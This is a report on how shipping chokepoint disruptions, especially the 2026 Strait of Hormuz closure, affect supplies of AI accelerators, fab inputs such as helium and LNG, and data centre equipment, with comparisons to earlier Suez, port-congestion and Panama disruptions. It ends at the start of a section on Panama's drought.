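# How Shipping Chokepoint Disruptions Affect the AI Hardware Supply Chain

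## How is AI hardware made, and which sea passages does it depend on?

Accelerators are chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. A handful of countries make accelerators, and the factories import fuel, gases, chemicals and machinery from many others. Some of these supplies have to pass through a chokepoint, a narrow or contested sea passage that carries much trade and is expensive or impossible for ships to avoid. The most troubled chokepoint in 2026 is the Strait of Hormuz, between Iran and Oman. Iran has restricted traffic through it since 28 February, and the crisis was still unresolved in early December.

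### From quartz to data centre

An accelerator starts as quartz. Refiners in Germany, the United States and Japan turn silicon from quartz into polysilicon, with impurities below one part in a billion. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon, pull a single crystal out of the melt and slice it into wafers, thin discs 30 cm across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, make about half of the world's wafers. Most of the rest come from Taiwan, Germany and South Korea.

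The wafers go to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. Most leading accelerators are made in TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, although TSMC has also begun making Nvidia processors in Arizona, and Huawei relies largely on fabs in China. The fab repeats the same cycle on each wafer dozens of times over roughly three months. Machines lay down a thin film, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, project a pattern onto it, etch the film where the pattern leaves it bare, and wash the wafer. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and Japanese firms dominate photoresist. Fabs also need helium, largely to cool wafers, and a great deal of electricity. Taiwan and South Korea generate much of their electricity from liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is natural gas cooled to a liquid for shipping.

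A processor also needs memory fast enough to keep it busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor, with vertical wiring running through the stack. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of theirs in South Korea. Micron, an American company, makes much of its memory in Japan and Taiwan.

Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory chips into one accelerator. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan. It sets the chips side by side on a thin layer of very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a package substrate, a layered board that connects the chips to the circuit board below. High-end substrates come mainly from Japan and Taiwan, and nearly all contain an insulating film from one Japanese company, Ajinomoto.

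Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese, then build the accelerators into servers in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and Southeast Asia. The servers go to data centres, which need transformers, switchgear, batteries, backup generators and cooling equipment to run them. The United States has the most data centre capacity, followed by China. Suppliers of the electrical equipment are more spread out, with large ones in China, South Korea, Japan, Mexico and Europe.

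Finished chips mostly travel by air because they are light and valuable. Sea passages matter mainly at the two ends of the supply chain, for the fuel and bulk materials that go into fabs and the heavy equipment that goes into data centres. If a shipment is late, how long a fab can keep running depends on its stock cover, the number of days its stored supplies would last at normal use with no new deliveries.

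### Five passages and their detours

| Passage | Width or capacity | Main cargoes | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strait of Hormuz | 34 km at its narrowest | Oil, LNG, helium, fertiliser, aluminium | None by sea; pipelines can take part of the oil |
| Bab el-Mandeb and Suez Canal | Strait under 30 km wide; canal 193 km long, without locks | Containers between Asia and Europe, oil, LNG | Round the Cape of Good Hope, often 10 to 14 days longer |
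| Strait of Malacca | Under 3 km at its tightest, near Singapore | Gulf oil and LNG for East Asia, containers | Sunda or Lombok Strait through Indonesia, up to a few days longer |
| Taiwan Strait | About 130 km at its narrowest | Containers, fuel and raw materials for East Asia | East of Taiwan, around a day longer |
| Panama Canal | About 36 ships a day through locks | Containers, grain, American gas and fuels for Asia | Suez, the Cape of Good Hope or the tip of South America, often two weeks or more longer |

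Hormuz differs from the other four passages because it is the only sea exit from the Persian Gulf. Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Iraq have no coast outside the Gulf. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its LNG passed through the strait. In 2024, about 84% of the crude went to Asia. Saudi Arabia can pump oil across the country to Yanbu on the Red Sea, and the United Arab Emirates can pump some to Fujairah, just outside the strait. Qatar has no similar route around the strait for its LNG.

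A detour can also pass through a second chokepoint. A tanker that loads at Yanbu and heads for Asia would normally leave the Red Sea through Bab el-Mandeb, within reach of the Houthi movement in Yemen. In September 2026, Houthi attacks and threats against Saudi-linked shipping sharply cut oil flows through the strait, and Saudi exports shifted back towards Hormuz. *Oil flows through Strait of Hormuz rise on Saudi pivot* (Gnana, 2026) put combined traffic through the region's three main oil chokepoints at 61% below prewar levels. Tankers can still leave Yanbu northwards, through Suez and then around Africa, but this is a very long route to Asia.

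Ships can avoid Malacca, Suez and Panama by taking longer routes, which require more fuel and more days at sea. Longer voyages also tie up ships, so freight rates rise even for cargoes that never use the affected route. The Taiwan Strait is wide, and ships bound for Japan or South Korea can easily go around it. A detour helps ships bound for Taiwan much less, because a blockade could cover the approaches on every side.

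### How a passage closes

Low water can reduce traffic through a sea passage. The Panama Canal fills its locks from a lake, and during the drought of 2023 its managers cut daily crossings from about 36 to 22. In a conflict, a strait can stay legally open and physically passable while nearly all traffic stops, because owners, insurers and crews each decide against the trip.

In the first week of March, Iran warned ships in the Strait of Hormuz by radio, then hit several of them with drones and projectiles. Ships entering dangerous waters need separate war-risk insurance, which underwriters usually price as a share of the ship's value per voyage. Just before the war, the rate for Hormuz rose from 0.125% to between 0.2% and 0.4%. For a tanker worth $100 million, that raised the premium for one passage from $125,000 to as much as $400,000. By 9 March, rates had reportedly risen four to six times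 in a week.

Even so, the premium alone probably did not keep the oil in the Gulf. A fivefold rise from 0.4% would cost that tanker $2 million. A supertanker carries about two million barrels, so that is $1 a barrel, when oil sold for over $100. The charge would matter more for cheaper cargo. The larger obstacles were the withdrawal, from 5 March, of the liability cover that ships need to trade, and the danger to crews. The strait's designation as a high-risk zone gave seafarers extra pay and the right to refuse the voyage. On 21 April the International Maritime Organization counted about 20,000 mariners and 2,000 ships stuck inside the Gulf.

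Mines disrupt shipping partly by creating doubt about which routes are safe. US officials said in August that contractors had dealt with more than 100 suspected mines and that the main shipping lanes were clear, yet in early December Iranian authorities were still attributing damage to mines outside their approved corridors. Ships also risk being seized and held for months. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* reports that Iran still held two container ships it had captured in April. It also cites the Washington Institute's count of 33 strikes on commercial shipping in November, 18 of them involving crude tankers.

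Governments can also close a route selectively, through permits and inspections. Iran set up a Persian Gulf Strait Authority in May to approve crossings, and by late August it had blacklisted 45 tankers for breaking its rules. Lawyers and naval planners call a law-enforcement restriction on some traffic a quarantine, and a military act that stops all traffic a blockade. The US operation that began in April was a blockade of Iran's ports and coast. The US Navy let ships pass if they were bound to or from other Gulf states, but those ships still had to deal with Iran's controls.

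### The 2026 Hormuz crisis

- 28 February: The United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran's Revolutionary Guards told ships that none might pass, and tracked traffic soon fell by about 70%.
- 2 to 4 March: Iran confirmed the closure and threatened any ship that tried to cross. It later made exceptions for countries it considered friendly. An attack later in March damaged Ras Laffan, Qatar's LNG export complex.
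- 8 April: The United States and Iran agreed a two-week ceasefire whose terms included reopening the strait.
- 13 April: After talks in Islamabad failed, the US Navy began blockading Iranian ports. Iran declared the strait open on 17 April and shut it again the next day.
- 17 June: The two presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. The United States lifted its blockade on 18 June. Two days later Iran said it had closed the strait again, which the US military denied.
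- 8 July: The truce broke down after Iran struck several merchant ships. The US blockade resumed on 14 July.
- 3 December: US forces were still enforcing the blockade and Iran was still attacking ships.

US Central Command, which ran the first blockade, says it lasted from 13 April to 18 June, in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. Central Command to resume Iran port blockade on Tuesday* (2026). Some chronologies end it on 29 May, but *U.S. Officially Ends Maritime Blockade of Iran* (Schuler, 2026) confirms the June date. It quotes the command's announcement from the day the blockade was lifted and a matching notice from the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), a naval body that advises merchant ships. By Central Command's count, its forces turned back more than 140 ships, disabled nine and let over 50 through with humanitarian supplies.

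### How much still gets through

At the start of December, JMIC put crossings at 6% of the prewar level. EconoTimes gives the prewar level as roughly 138 ships a day, so 6% is about eight. The figure counts only ships that broadcast their position by transponder. Many crews now switch their transponders off, and electronic jamming in the area makes even the visible tracks less reliable.

Actual traffic can be far greater than visible traffic. On 24 August, ship-trackers saw two tankers cross the Strait of Hormuz, both entering the Gulf. MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low* (2026) also reported a provisional estimate from the tracking company Vortexa that 5 million barrels of oil crossed that day. Carrying that much oil out would take at least two or three loaded supertankers, but the visible count included none.

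The gap was even wider in October. For the week to 18 October, hormuz.now's live tracking page, *Is the Strait of Hormuz Open?*, showed visible tanker tonnage at 1% of normal, while Kpler, another tracking company, made a preliminary estimate of about 14 million barrels a day, or 82% of the prewar flow. The visible percentages are also hard to compare with one another, because hormuz.now measures against a baseline of 84.8 commercial ships a day and JMIC against 138. hormuz.now's 4% in October and JMIC's 6% in December are therefore little help in judging whether traffic grew in between.

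Analysts estimate the hidden flow of oil through the Strait of Hormuz from satellite images, port loadings and cargoes that later turn up outside the Gulf. Some of it moves by ship-to-ship transfer: one tanker carries oil through the strait and pumps it into a second waiting off Oman, whose owner never has to send it into the Gulf. In the week to 11 November, Kpler counted 5.66 million barrels a day on tankers sailing straight through and 2.60 million moving by transfer, according to FleetLeaks' *Hormuz Strait Oil Throughput Falls to 54% of Prewar Levels* (2026). The total rose from 8.26 million barrels a day to 9.25 million in the week to 24 November, compared with 17.14 million before the war.

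Other estimates are higher. EconoTimes' *Johnston Estimates a Rolling Weekly Total of About Seven Ship Attacks* gave 10 to 12 million barrels a day at the start of December, down from a peak in late September. That would be 58% to 70% of Kpler's baseline. Between half and two-thirds of the oil seems to have been getting through, with a wide margin of error, though almost none of it appeared in public ship counts. Pipelines carried additional oil. In mid-October, total Middle Eastern oil exports by all routes were above their prewar level, at over 24 million barrels a day.

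LNG shipments recovered later and less than oil. Ras Laffan has run below capacity since the March attack, and The National's *Qatar extends LNG force majeure as Hormuz disruption threatens winter supply* (2026) reported that suspended deliveries to Asian and European buyers would stay suspended into November and early December. Qatar suspended them under force majeure, a contract clause that frees a supplier from deliveries prevented by events outside its control. Some cargoes still left Ras Laffan. gCaptain's *Qatar LNG Loadings Pick Up to Around Half of Pre-War Levels* (2026) reported an average of about 11 departures per ten days in October and 13 to 15 in early November, the latter roughly half the prewar pace. October's pace was therefore around 40% of the prewar level, while oil reached 82% at one point that month.

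Loading figures also don't show how many ships left the Gulf. Only 11 laden Qatari tankers did so in the ten days to 8 November, and gCaptain cautions that the counts of both loadings and departures are hard to verify because most of the ships hide their positions. Still, exports were rising. *Qatar LNG exports hit highest level since war began* (Rahman, 2026) reported a projection of 3.3 million tonnes for November, which is also about half of the more than 6 million tonnes Qatar used to export each month. By late November, then, oil and LNG were moving through the strait at similar fractions of their old volumes, partly because oil had fallen back.

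Oil and gas losses were less even over the whole period. FleetLeaks reports that the International Energy Agency put them at 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas by the end of October, after eight months of war. The oil equals a little over five months of prewar flow through Hormuz, based on Kpler's figure. The gas equals nearly seven months of Qatar's exports, if all of it would have been shipped as LNG. These conversions are rough, and the agency's totals may include losses outside the strait, but buyers of Gulf gas clearly went short for longer than buyers of Gulf oil.

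Tanker counts are little help in estimating helium exports, because helium leaves Qatar in insulated containers aboard container ships. Qatar supplied around a third of the world's helium before the war and extracts it at Ras Laffan from the same gas that it turns into LNG. Helium production is unlikely to have recovered much faster than gas processing there, so about half the prewar rate is a reasonable upper estimate for November. Deliveries may have been lower because container ships were also under attack, and one of them, the *GFS Pride*, sank on 13 October.

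## Which inputs to AI computing go by ship, and which by air?

Air freight carries more than 99% of world trade in memory chips, 68% in data storage units and 56% in servers, according to IATA's *Air Cargo, Trade, and Economic Growth in 2025*, a brief from the airlines' trade association. Many of the other servers cross from Mexico into the United States by truck rather than going by ship.

The table gives the usual pattern for each input, including the fuel, bulk materials and heavy equipment that go by sea.

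| Input | Main origin and destination | Transport | Sea passage used | Stock cover | Time to find a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Taiwan to server plants in Asia, Mexico and the US | Air | None | Unknown | Years, for a new fab |
| HBM | South Korea to Taiwan | Air | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| Blank wafers | Japan to Taiwan, South Korea and the US | Air and sea, split unknown | Approaches to Taiwan | Unknown | Unknown |
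| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands, Japan and the US to Taiwan and South Korea | Mostly air | None for those that fly | Built to order | No other maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines |
| Servers | Taiwan, Southeast Asia and Mexico to the US and Europe | 56% air, the rest by truck and sea | Suez or the Cape for those that sail to Europe | Unknown | Unknown |
| Package substrates | Japan and Taiwan to packaging plants, mostly in Taiwan | Air and sea, split unknown | Approaches to Taiwan | Unknown | Unknown |
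| Helium | Qatar and the US to South Korea and Taiwan | Sea | Hormuz, for Qatari helium | Disputed: a week to six months | Unknown |
| Bulk chemicals | Sulphur from the Gulf and bromine from Israel to East Asia | Sea | Hormuz for sulphur, Red Sea or the Cape for bromine | Unknown | Unknown |
| LNG | Qatar, Australia and the US to Taiwan and South Korea | Sea | Hormuz, for Qatari LNG | About 11 days in Taiwan | Weeks, if cargoes are for sale |
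| Large transformers | South Korea, Europe and Mexico to the US | Sea, then rail or heavy truck | Panama, for some Asian units | Unknown | Often two years or more |
| Large gas turbines | US, Germany and Japan to power sites worldwide | Mostly sea | Varies | Unknown | Several years |

Companies rarely publish their stocks, and estimates can differ widely. For South Korean helium, bne IntelliNews' *South Korean industry faces crisis over critical material shortages* reported early industry estimates of six months' supply, but also that analysts warned most plants keep only about a week's working inventory. Both could be true if suppliers hold most of the gas away from the plants.

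The last column covers different kinds of delay. A power company can replace an LNG cargo by outbidding another buyer and waiting for the ship, but a data centre that needs a transformer usually has to wait for a manufacturer to build one.

### Why finished chips fly

In IATA's sample of 42 countries, a kilogram of air cargo was worth about 72 times as much as a kilogram of sea cargo in 2025. Air freight carried 0.8% of trade by weight and 29.5% by value, while ships carried 87.1% by weight and 44.4% by value. AI-related goods made up 7% of air cargo by weight and 53.5% by value, so they were worth about 15 times as much per kilogram as the rest of air cargo.

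An accelerator and a large power transformer are near the two extremes. The accelerator's price below is an illustrative figure from Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). The two weights, the transformer's price and the 10% annual cost of capital are round assumptions. The air freight rate is for shipments from China to the United States in the first week of the war, from Bloomberg's *Air Cargo Rates Climb as Capacity Strains Widen* (2026).

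| | Accelerator | Large power transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $40,000 | $5 million |
| Weight | 2 kg, packed | 250 tonnes |
| Value per kilogram | $20,000 | $20 |
| Air freight at $6.90 per kilogram | $14 | $1.7 million |
| Cost of capital for a month in transit | $333 | $42,000 |
| The same, per kilogram | $167 | $0.17 |

A month's delay would cost the accelerator's owner over 20 times as much as flying the accelerator. Flying the transformer would cost about 40 times as much as the delay, and no aircraft in service could lift it in one piece. Both results would hold even if the assumptions were considerably off.

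By the same figures, air freight that saves a month pays for itself in capital costs alone if a product is worth more than roughly $830 a kilogram (12 months × $6.90 ÷ 10%), ignoring the much smaller cost of sea freight. A full rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs weighs about 1.4 tonnes and sells for roughly $3 million, or over $2,000 a kilogram, so it is also worth flying.

When computing power is scarce, delay costs more in lost rent than in interest. Epoch AI puts the rent of an Nvidia H100, an older accelerator, at roughly $2 an hour. An H100 that spent a month at sea would lose up to $1,440 in rent, or about 100 times the cost of sending it by air.

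Fragility is another reason to send equipment by air. A Cathay Cargo manager quoted in The STAT Trade Times' *Flying compute economy* says small jolts can spoil the calibration of lithography machines, so ground crews drive forklifts slowly and add extra straps. In the same article, a manager at the freight company Flexport reports a strong push to save money by moving parts of the supply chain onto ships, including fast ones, but calls this far too risky for sensitive cargo.

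An input with a low value per kilogram can still be important. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre gets all its power through one transformer, and its H100s are already installed. If each chip uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, the site can run around 70,000 of them. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, a month without the transformer would lose about $100 million in rent.

### A test of exposure

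How far the closure of a sea passage threatens an input depends on:

1. the share of supply that normally uses the passage;
2. whether a detour exists, and how much time it adds;
3. how long stocks last, compared with the time needed to find a replacement;
4. whether production stops without the input.

Commentators sometimes quote the share of a material that comes from a region instead of the share that ships through the chokepoint. Early in the Iran war, South Korea's industry ministry listed 14 chip supplies besides helium for which the country relies heavily on the Middle East. The list includes bromine and chip inspection equipment, according to Evertiq's *South Korea flags risk to semiconductor materials amid Iran conflict* (2026). But South Korea's bromine comes almost entirely from Israel, which has no coast on the Persian Gulf. Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026)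 wrongly counts bromine among the materials that pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

Bromine and LNG show how the share of supply that normally passes through a chokepoint can mislead. South Korea gets almost all its bromine from Israel, and the shortest sea route between them runs through the Red Sea and Bab el-Mandeb, so by that measure almost all of its supply is exposed to a closure there. But ships can go round Africa instead. The first cargo to take the detour arrives perhaps two weeks late, but later cargoes can arrive at the usual intervals if there are enough ships. Buyers then need enough stock to cover one delay.

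Taiwan gets a little over a third of its LNG from the Middle East and keeps about 11 days in reserve, according to the Financial Times' *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*. Qatar can ship its LNG only through Hormuz. If other suppliers keep delivering and consumption stays the same, the reserve has to cover only the missing share, so it lasts for 11 days divided by that share, or about a month. Within that time, Taiwan has to find other sellers and receive their shipments. LNG is clearly a more urgent problem than bromine, even though bromine would rank as nearly three times as exposed by share of supply alone.

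Concentration of supply can mislead in the same way. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares, so that a single supplier scores 10,000. Leading-edge lithography reaches that maximum, while HBM scores 4,174. Yet ASML's lithography machines can travel from the Netherlands to Taiwan by air. The index is useful for the third part of the test, since a buyer with one supplier cannot switch to another.

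On the fourth part, Akimitsu argues that losing an upstream input is a much greater danger than paying more for it, because the input is a small part of the final product's cost. Epoch AI's illustrative figures support this. A GPU that sells for $40,000 might cost TSMC $5,000 to make, so chipmakers can outbid most other industries for scarce gas or power. But outbidding them doesn't help if the gas is stuck in port or no suitable container is free to carry it.

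### Air freight in the 2026 war

Chips sent by air avoid the straits, but they depend on open airspace, airports and jet fuel. Before the war, Doha and Dubai were two of the world's largest air cargo hubs. In slides for Qatar Airways Cargo, Rodriguez Moreno (2025) promoted Doha as a link between the chip industries of Japan, South Korea, China, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, for both finished chips and chipmaking machines.

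The attacks on Iran grounded flights at both hubs. Insurance Journal (2026) reported on 5 March that the world had lost 22% of its air cargo capacity, according to the consultancy Aevean. Two weeks later, TechCentral.ie's *War in Iran disrupts chip supplies to Europe* (2026) gave an estimate of 9% from the logistics company DSV. IATA (2026) found that capacity for all of March was 4.7% lower than a year earlier. The three figures may not conflict, because the first covers the days just after the hubs shut, and IATA's comparison with March 2025 understates the loss if capacity had grown before the war.

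The closures reduced the cargo on some flights that used the Gulf only as a stopover. Eight Cathay Pacific freighters a week had stopped in Dubai on the way to Europe. Dominic Perret, the airline's cargo director, wrote in *From the Main Deck* (2026) that by 2 April five of them were flying direct and had to carry less cargo. An aircraft has a maximum take-off weight, so extra fuel for a longer flight takes the place of freight. Cathay had also cancelled its freighter services to Dubai and Riyadh until further notice.

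Jet fuel also rose from $95.95 a barrel to $197 in the four weeks to 20 March, according to Perret. About $39 of the increase came from crude oil and $62 from refining. Cathay had hedged around 30% of the crude part and none of the refining part, so its hedges could have covered at most about 12% of the rise. Fuel made up some 30% of the airline's operating costs in 2025, so a lasting doubling of the price would add nearly a third to its total costs. The closure of Hormuz therefore raised the cost of flying chips even on routes far from the Gulf.

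Prices also rose because there was less space. Rates from Southeast Asia to Europe rose over 6% in the first week, to $3.82 a kilogram, and those from China to the United States rose 15%. Niall van de Wouw of Xeneta, which tracks freight prices, attributed the increases more to lost capacity at the Gulf hubs than to fuel, RTÉ reported.

Cargo companies soon found other routes. Macao News reported that some forwarders sent goods through Bangkok and Singapore instead of Dubai, at higher rates. By mid-March, air cargo between China and the Middle East was recovering on routes north of the Gulf hubs, according to Caixin Global's *China-Middle East air cargo recovers as routes shift north from Gulf hubs* (2026).

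Flexport had arranged three routes in advance for a large networking and AI infrastructure company that ships from Hanoi to Guadalajara, Mexico. When Qatar Airways and Cargolux stopped flying the first route, the company could still send goods through Los Angeles, either on other airlines from Hanoi or on Flexport's chartered plane from Shanghai. Hanoi also faced a possible shortage of jet fuel, but trucks could take the cargo to Shanghai. The STAT Trade Times reports minimal disruption to this customer. However, Flexport was describing its own service, and a smaller buyer might not have had three routes ready.

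### What happened to deliveries of chips, tools and wafers

Delays were clearest in Europe. TechCentral.ie reported, in a summary of CNBC's coverage, that some chipmakers, carmakers and contract manufacturers there received chips late and that some manufacturers cut their imports. Many had enough stock to last between a week and several months. Buyers of advanced chips and engineering equipment generally paid the higher freight rates, while buyers of cheaper goods were more likely to use up their stocks and wait. This suggests that AI hardware still went by air, while cheaper electronics no longer did.

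Most AI hardware flies to the United States across the Pacific, well away from the Gulf. Its buyers had to pay more, but their shipments didn't depend on Dubai's airport.

The evidence suggests little disruption to deliveries of chipmaking machines. ASML flies its extreme-ultraviolet systems in special containers, one of which is pictured in NL Times' *ASML reports €2.8 bil. profit in Q1* (2026). It sold 67 new lithography systems in the first quarter of 2026, down from 94 in the previous quarter, according to Techzine's *ASML reports growth despite lower quarterly revenue*. Revenue was slightly above analysts' forecasts, though, and ASML raised its own forecast for the year. A serious delivery problem would probably have hurt both. Delays of a week or two might not show up in these figures, especially as the war covered only the last month of the quarter.

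The evidence on wafers is weaker. In the Financial Times column cited above, Tej Parikh wrote that Cathay's freight division handles about 30% of the world's wafer transport and had limited access to its Dubai hub, and gave this as an example of delayed chip deliveries. The column appeared in the newspaper's Sunday newsletter, probably on 22 March, since Semafor quoted it on 23 March. The investment site Female Invest republished the text with credit to the newspaper.

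Parikh names no source for the 30%, and Perret's account of the disruption doesn't mention wafers. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't mean 30% of wafers were at risk. Blank wafers travel largely from Japan to other parts of East Asia, and TSMC packages most of its processed AI wafers in Taiwan, so neither journey passes near Dubai. The closure would mainly have affected wafers travelling between Asia and Europe, and neither Parikh nor Perret says how many of those arrived late.

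### Air freight after the first shock

World air cargo recovered within months. Tonnage in June was 9% higher than a year earlier, according to data company WorldACD's figures in TradeArabia's *Global air cargo volumes, rates up in H1 despite Mideast disruptions* (2026). The recovery was much less even in the Gulf, where, according to The Loadstar, the region's own airlines rebuilt capacity while foreign ones stayed away.

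Cathay planned to resume freighter flights to Riyadh on 1 August, but postponed them when tensions rose again in July. Cargo Newswire's *Cathay Cargo postpones Middle East freighter restart amid renewed regional tensions* reports that Cargolux also postponed its return to Dubai. Cathay's passenger flights to the Middle East, which also carry freight, will stay suspended until early 2027, according to ch-aviation's *Cathay Pacific extends Middle East halt to early 1Q27*. Dubai-based Emirates is nonetheless seeking more of this trade, and launched a cargo service for AI equipment in November, according to TradeArabia's *Emirates SkyCargo launches AI Tech to move AI infrastructure* (2026).

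Space on aircraft was still tight in late November. Average spot rates rose by 5% in a week even though jet fuel was getting cheaper, according to TradeArabia's *Transatlantic rate rises help lift global air cargo spot prices* (2026). Cargo Newswire reported that Van de Wouw blamed unusually full aircraft on both geopolitical disruption and demand from the chip and AI industries. In *Asia to North America*, John (2026) called that route the hottest in air cargo because of AI hardware.

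Air freight scored high on share and necessity in the four-part test in 2026, but aircraft could take other routes. The observed harm was higher prices and some late deliveries. Rerouting would not get around an airspace closure around Taiwan, because the chips have to leave from there.

### What trade data miss

Customs records aren't detailed enough to make the table precise. The six-digit product codes that countries share put AI servers in the same categories as ordinary ones. HBM shares a code with other memory chips, and helium shares one with neon, krypton and xenon. Some countries add their own digits to separate these products, but their categories don't always match.

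IATA defines "AI-related goods" very broadly. Its total for 2025 is $3.9 trillion, while the same brief puts world spending on AI at close to $1 trillion. Much of the total must be electronics with other uses, and a component can be counted more than once if it crosses several borders. The 56% air share for servers covers all servers, not just those used for AI. AI servers are unusually valuable, so a larger share of them probably goes by air, but the data don't show how much larger.

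The means of transport is often missing too. The 42 countries in IATA's main sample account for only 37% of world trade. The brief groups unknown transport with trucks, trains and pipelines in a category that makes up 26.1% of the sample's trade by value.

Even complete customs records would generally show only where goods came from and how they crossed the border, not the route they took. A container of chemicals sent from Rotterdam to Busan looks the same in the statistics whether it went through Suez or round Africa. Ship-tracking data show the route but not the containers' contents. The United States makes many import manifests public, which helps match cargo to ships, but most shipments of chip materials go to Asia. Analysts usually have to infer the route from the origin and destination, which is less reliable in a crisis, when ships change course.

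## What did earlier shipping disruptions do to chip and electronics supply?

Since 2021, four disruptions have each delayed a large amount of sea trade. Electronics arrived late and cost more to ship, and a few European car factories closed for days, but there is little sign that any chip plant stopped production because of shipping delays. The chip shortage that began in 2020 did far more damage. Most of its causes lay outside shipping, but people often cite it as a shipping crisis because it overlapped with two of the four disruptions.

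Where the table gives dollar rates, they are for a 40-foot container, averaged over the main routes by the shipping consultancy Drewry.

| Disruption | Traffic lost | Delay | Freight rates | Effect on electronics and factories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suez grounding, March 2021 | All canal traffic for six days | One to two weeks | Already high, and higher by May | Late parts and goods, mainly in Europe |
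| Port congestion, 2021–22 | Up to about 14% of container ship capacity tied up | Up to two months from China to the US | $1,400 in 2019, $10,400 in September 2021 | Late electronics, more competition for air freight |
| Panama drought, 2023–24 | Up to 39% of daily crossings | About 15 days on average | Some ships paid millions of dollars for a slot | Little sign of any |
| Red Sea attacks, from late 2023 | About 89% of container capacity through Suez | 10 to 14 days | $1,400 in November 2023, $5,900 in July 2024 | Car plants in Germany, Belgium and Hungary stopped for 3 to 14 days |

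### The arithmetic of a detour

Suppose a factory uses *q* units of a part each day, and the ships that carry it switch to a route that takes *D* days longer. Ships already past the closed passage arrive on time, then nothing arrives for *D* days, and then deliveries resume at *q* units a day. The total shortfall is *qD* units, whether the passage stays closed for a month or for two years. For example, a factory that uses 1,000 circuit boards a day falls 10,000 boards short if the new route adds ten days.

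If deliveries stop for *D* days, a factory with enough stock for *S* days loses *D* − *S* days of production, or none if *S* is at least *D*. Afterward it has less stock than before, so it is more vulnerable to a second delay until it orders extra.

All this assumes that there are enough ships. If one ship leaves every day on a 30-day voyage, 30 ships are at sea at any time. If the voyage takes 40 days, daily departures require 40 ships, a third more. Without the extra ten, ships leave only three-quarters as often, and the factory is short of 250 boards every day until someone finds more ships.

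Real services usually need a smaller increase in ships, because a detour doesn't lengthen the time they spend in port. Maritime Professional's *Red Sea Return Imminent for Container Shipping* (2025) gives the example of a CMA CGM service between South Asia and the US East Coast. A full loop takes 77 days through Suez and 91 days around Africa. Weekly departures therefore require 13 ships instead of 11, an increase of 18%.

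When a supplier is cut off, the shortage keeps growing. If a third of the factory's boards come from a supplier with no other shipping route, the shortage grows by a third of a day's use every day. After 30 days, it is as large as the shortage from a ten-day detour. After 280 days, about how long the Hormuz crisis had lasted by early December, it is more than nine times as large.

### Suez and the congested ports

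On 23 March 2021 the *Ever Given*, a 400-metre container ship, ran aground and blocked the Suez Canal. Salvage crews freed it on 29 March. More than 360 ships were waiting by then, and the backlog lasted until 3 April. Most delayed cargo therefore arrived one to two weeks late. The containers on the *Ever Given* itself were months late, because Egypt held the ship until July in a dispute over compensation.

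Rates from Shanghai to Rotterdam passed $10,000 per container in late May. They were already several times their pre-pandemic level before the six-day blockage, so it is hard to say how much the blockage added. The blockage also worsened existing congestion by sending ships into European ports in bunches and delaying the return of empty containers to Asia.

That congestion came from a surge in demand, as people during the pandemic spent less on services and more on goods, including many electronics. COVID-19 outbreaks also closed terminals and left ports short of workers. Yantian, which exports much of Shenzhen's electronics, ran at about 30% of its normal rate for part of June 2021. On 9 January 2022, 109 container ships were queuing for Los Angeles and Long Beach. By Flexport's measure, goods took around 50 days to get from a Chinese supplier through an American port in 2019, and over 110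 days in early 2022.

Queues tie up ships just as detours do. Sea-Intelligence, a shipping analysis company, estimated that delays were tying up about 14% of the world's container ship capacity in January 2022. This loss of capacity explains why rates rose sevenfold although no passage was closed for most of the period, and why they rose even on routes with little congestion.

Chips mostly traveled by air, so the congestion affected them by raising the price of air freight. Some importers switched from ships to planes at a time when airlines had grounded many of the passenger planes that normally carry freight in their holds. Air cargo demand in 2021 was about 7% higher than in 2019, while capacity was 11% lower. Even so, freight is a tiny part of an accelerator's cost. Tripling the $14 air freight charge in the earlier example would add $28 to a $40,000 product.

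### Why the pandemic chip shortage was mostly not a shipping problem

In spring 2020, carmakers closed their plants and cancelled chip orders. People working from home bought computers, and PC sales rose by about 13% in 2020 and 15% in 2021. Chipmakers sold the carmakers' unused capacity to electronics companies. When car sales recovered in autumn 2020, carmakers had to wait behind other customers, and a new order takes several months to make, package and test. Many of the missing parts were cheap controllers and power chips made with old processes, for which few companies were building new fabs.

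Fires, a storm and lockdowns then cut chip output. A fire shut an Asahi Kasei Microdevices fab in Japan in October 2020, and a winter storm cut power to Samsung, NXP and Infineon fabs in Texas in February 2021. On 19 March, four days before the *Ever Given* ran aground, a fire broke out at a Renesas car-chip plant in Naka, Japan. Renesas needed about three months to restore the plant's capacity. Later that year, lockdowns in Malaysia slowed the plants that package and test chips. Worried buyers worsened the shortage by ordering more than they needed, and Huawei stockpiled chips before US sanctions took effect in September 2020.

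The US Commerce Department surveyed about 150 companies on the chip shortage and published the results in January 2022. Chip buyers' median inventory fell from 40 days' supply in 2019 to under five days' in 2021, while median demand rose by 17%. Fabs were running at over 90% of capacity, and companies most often named a lack of fab capacity as the bottleneck.

The timing also counts against shipping as the main cause. The shortage began in autumn 2020, months before the Suez grounding, and some car chips were still scarce in 2023, after container rates had fallen most of the way back. The rush to buy goods helped cause both crises, so their overlap is weak evidence that one caused the other.

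Shipping probably contributed slightly to the chip shortage by delaying materials and parts for new equipment and raising the cost of air freight, though it is hard to be more exact. Low chip inventories made transport more important than usual, because a company with five days of chips would run out during a one-week delay.

### Panama's drought

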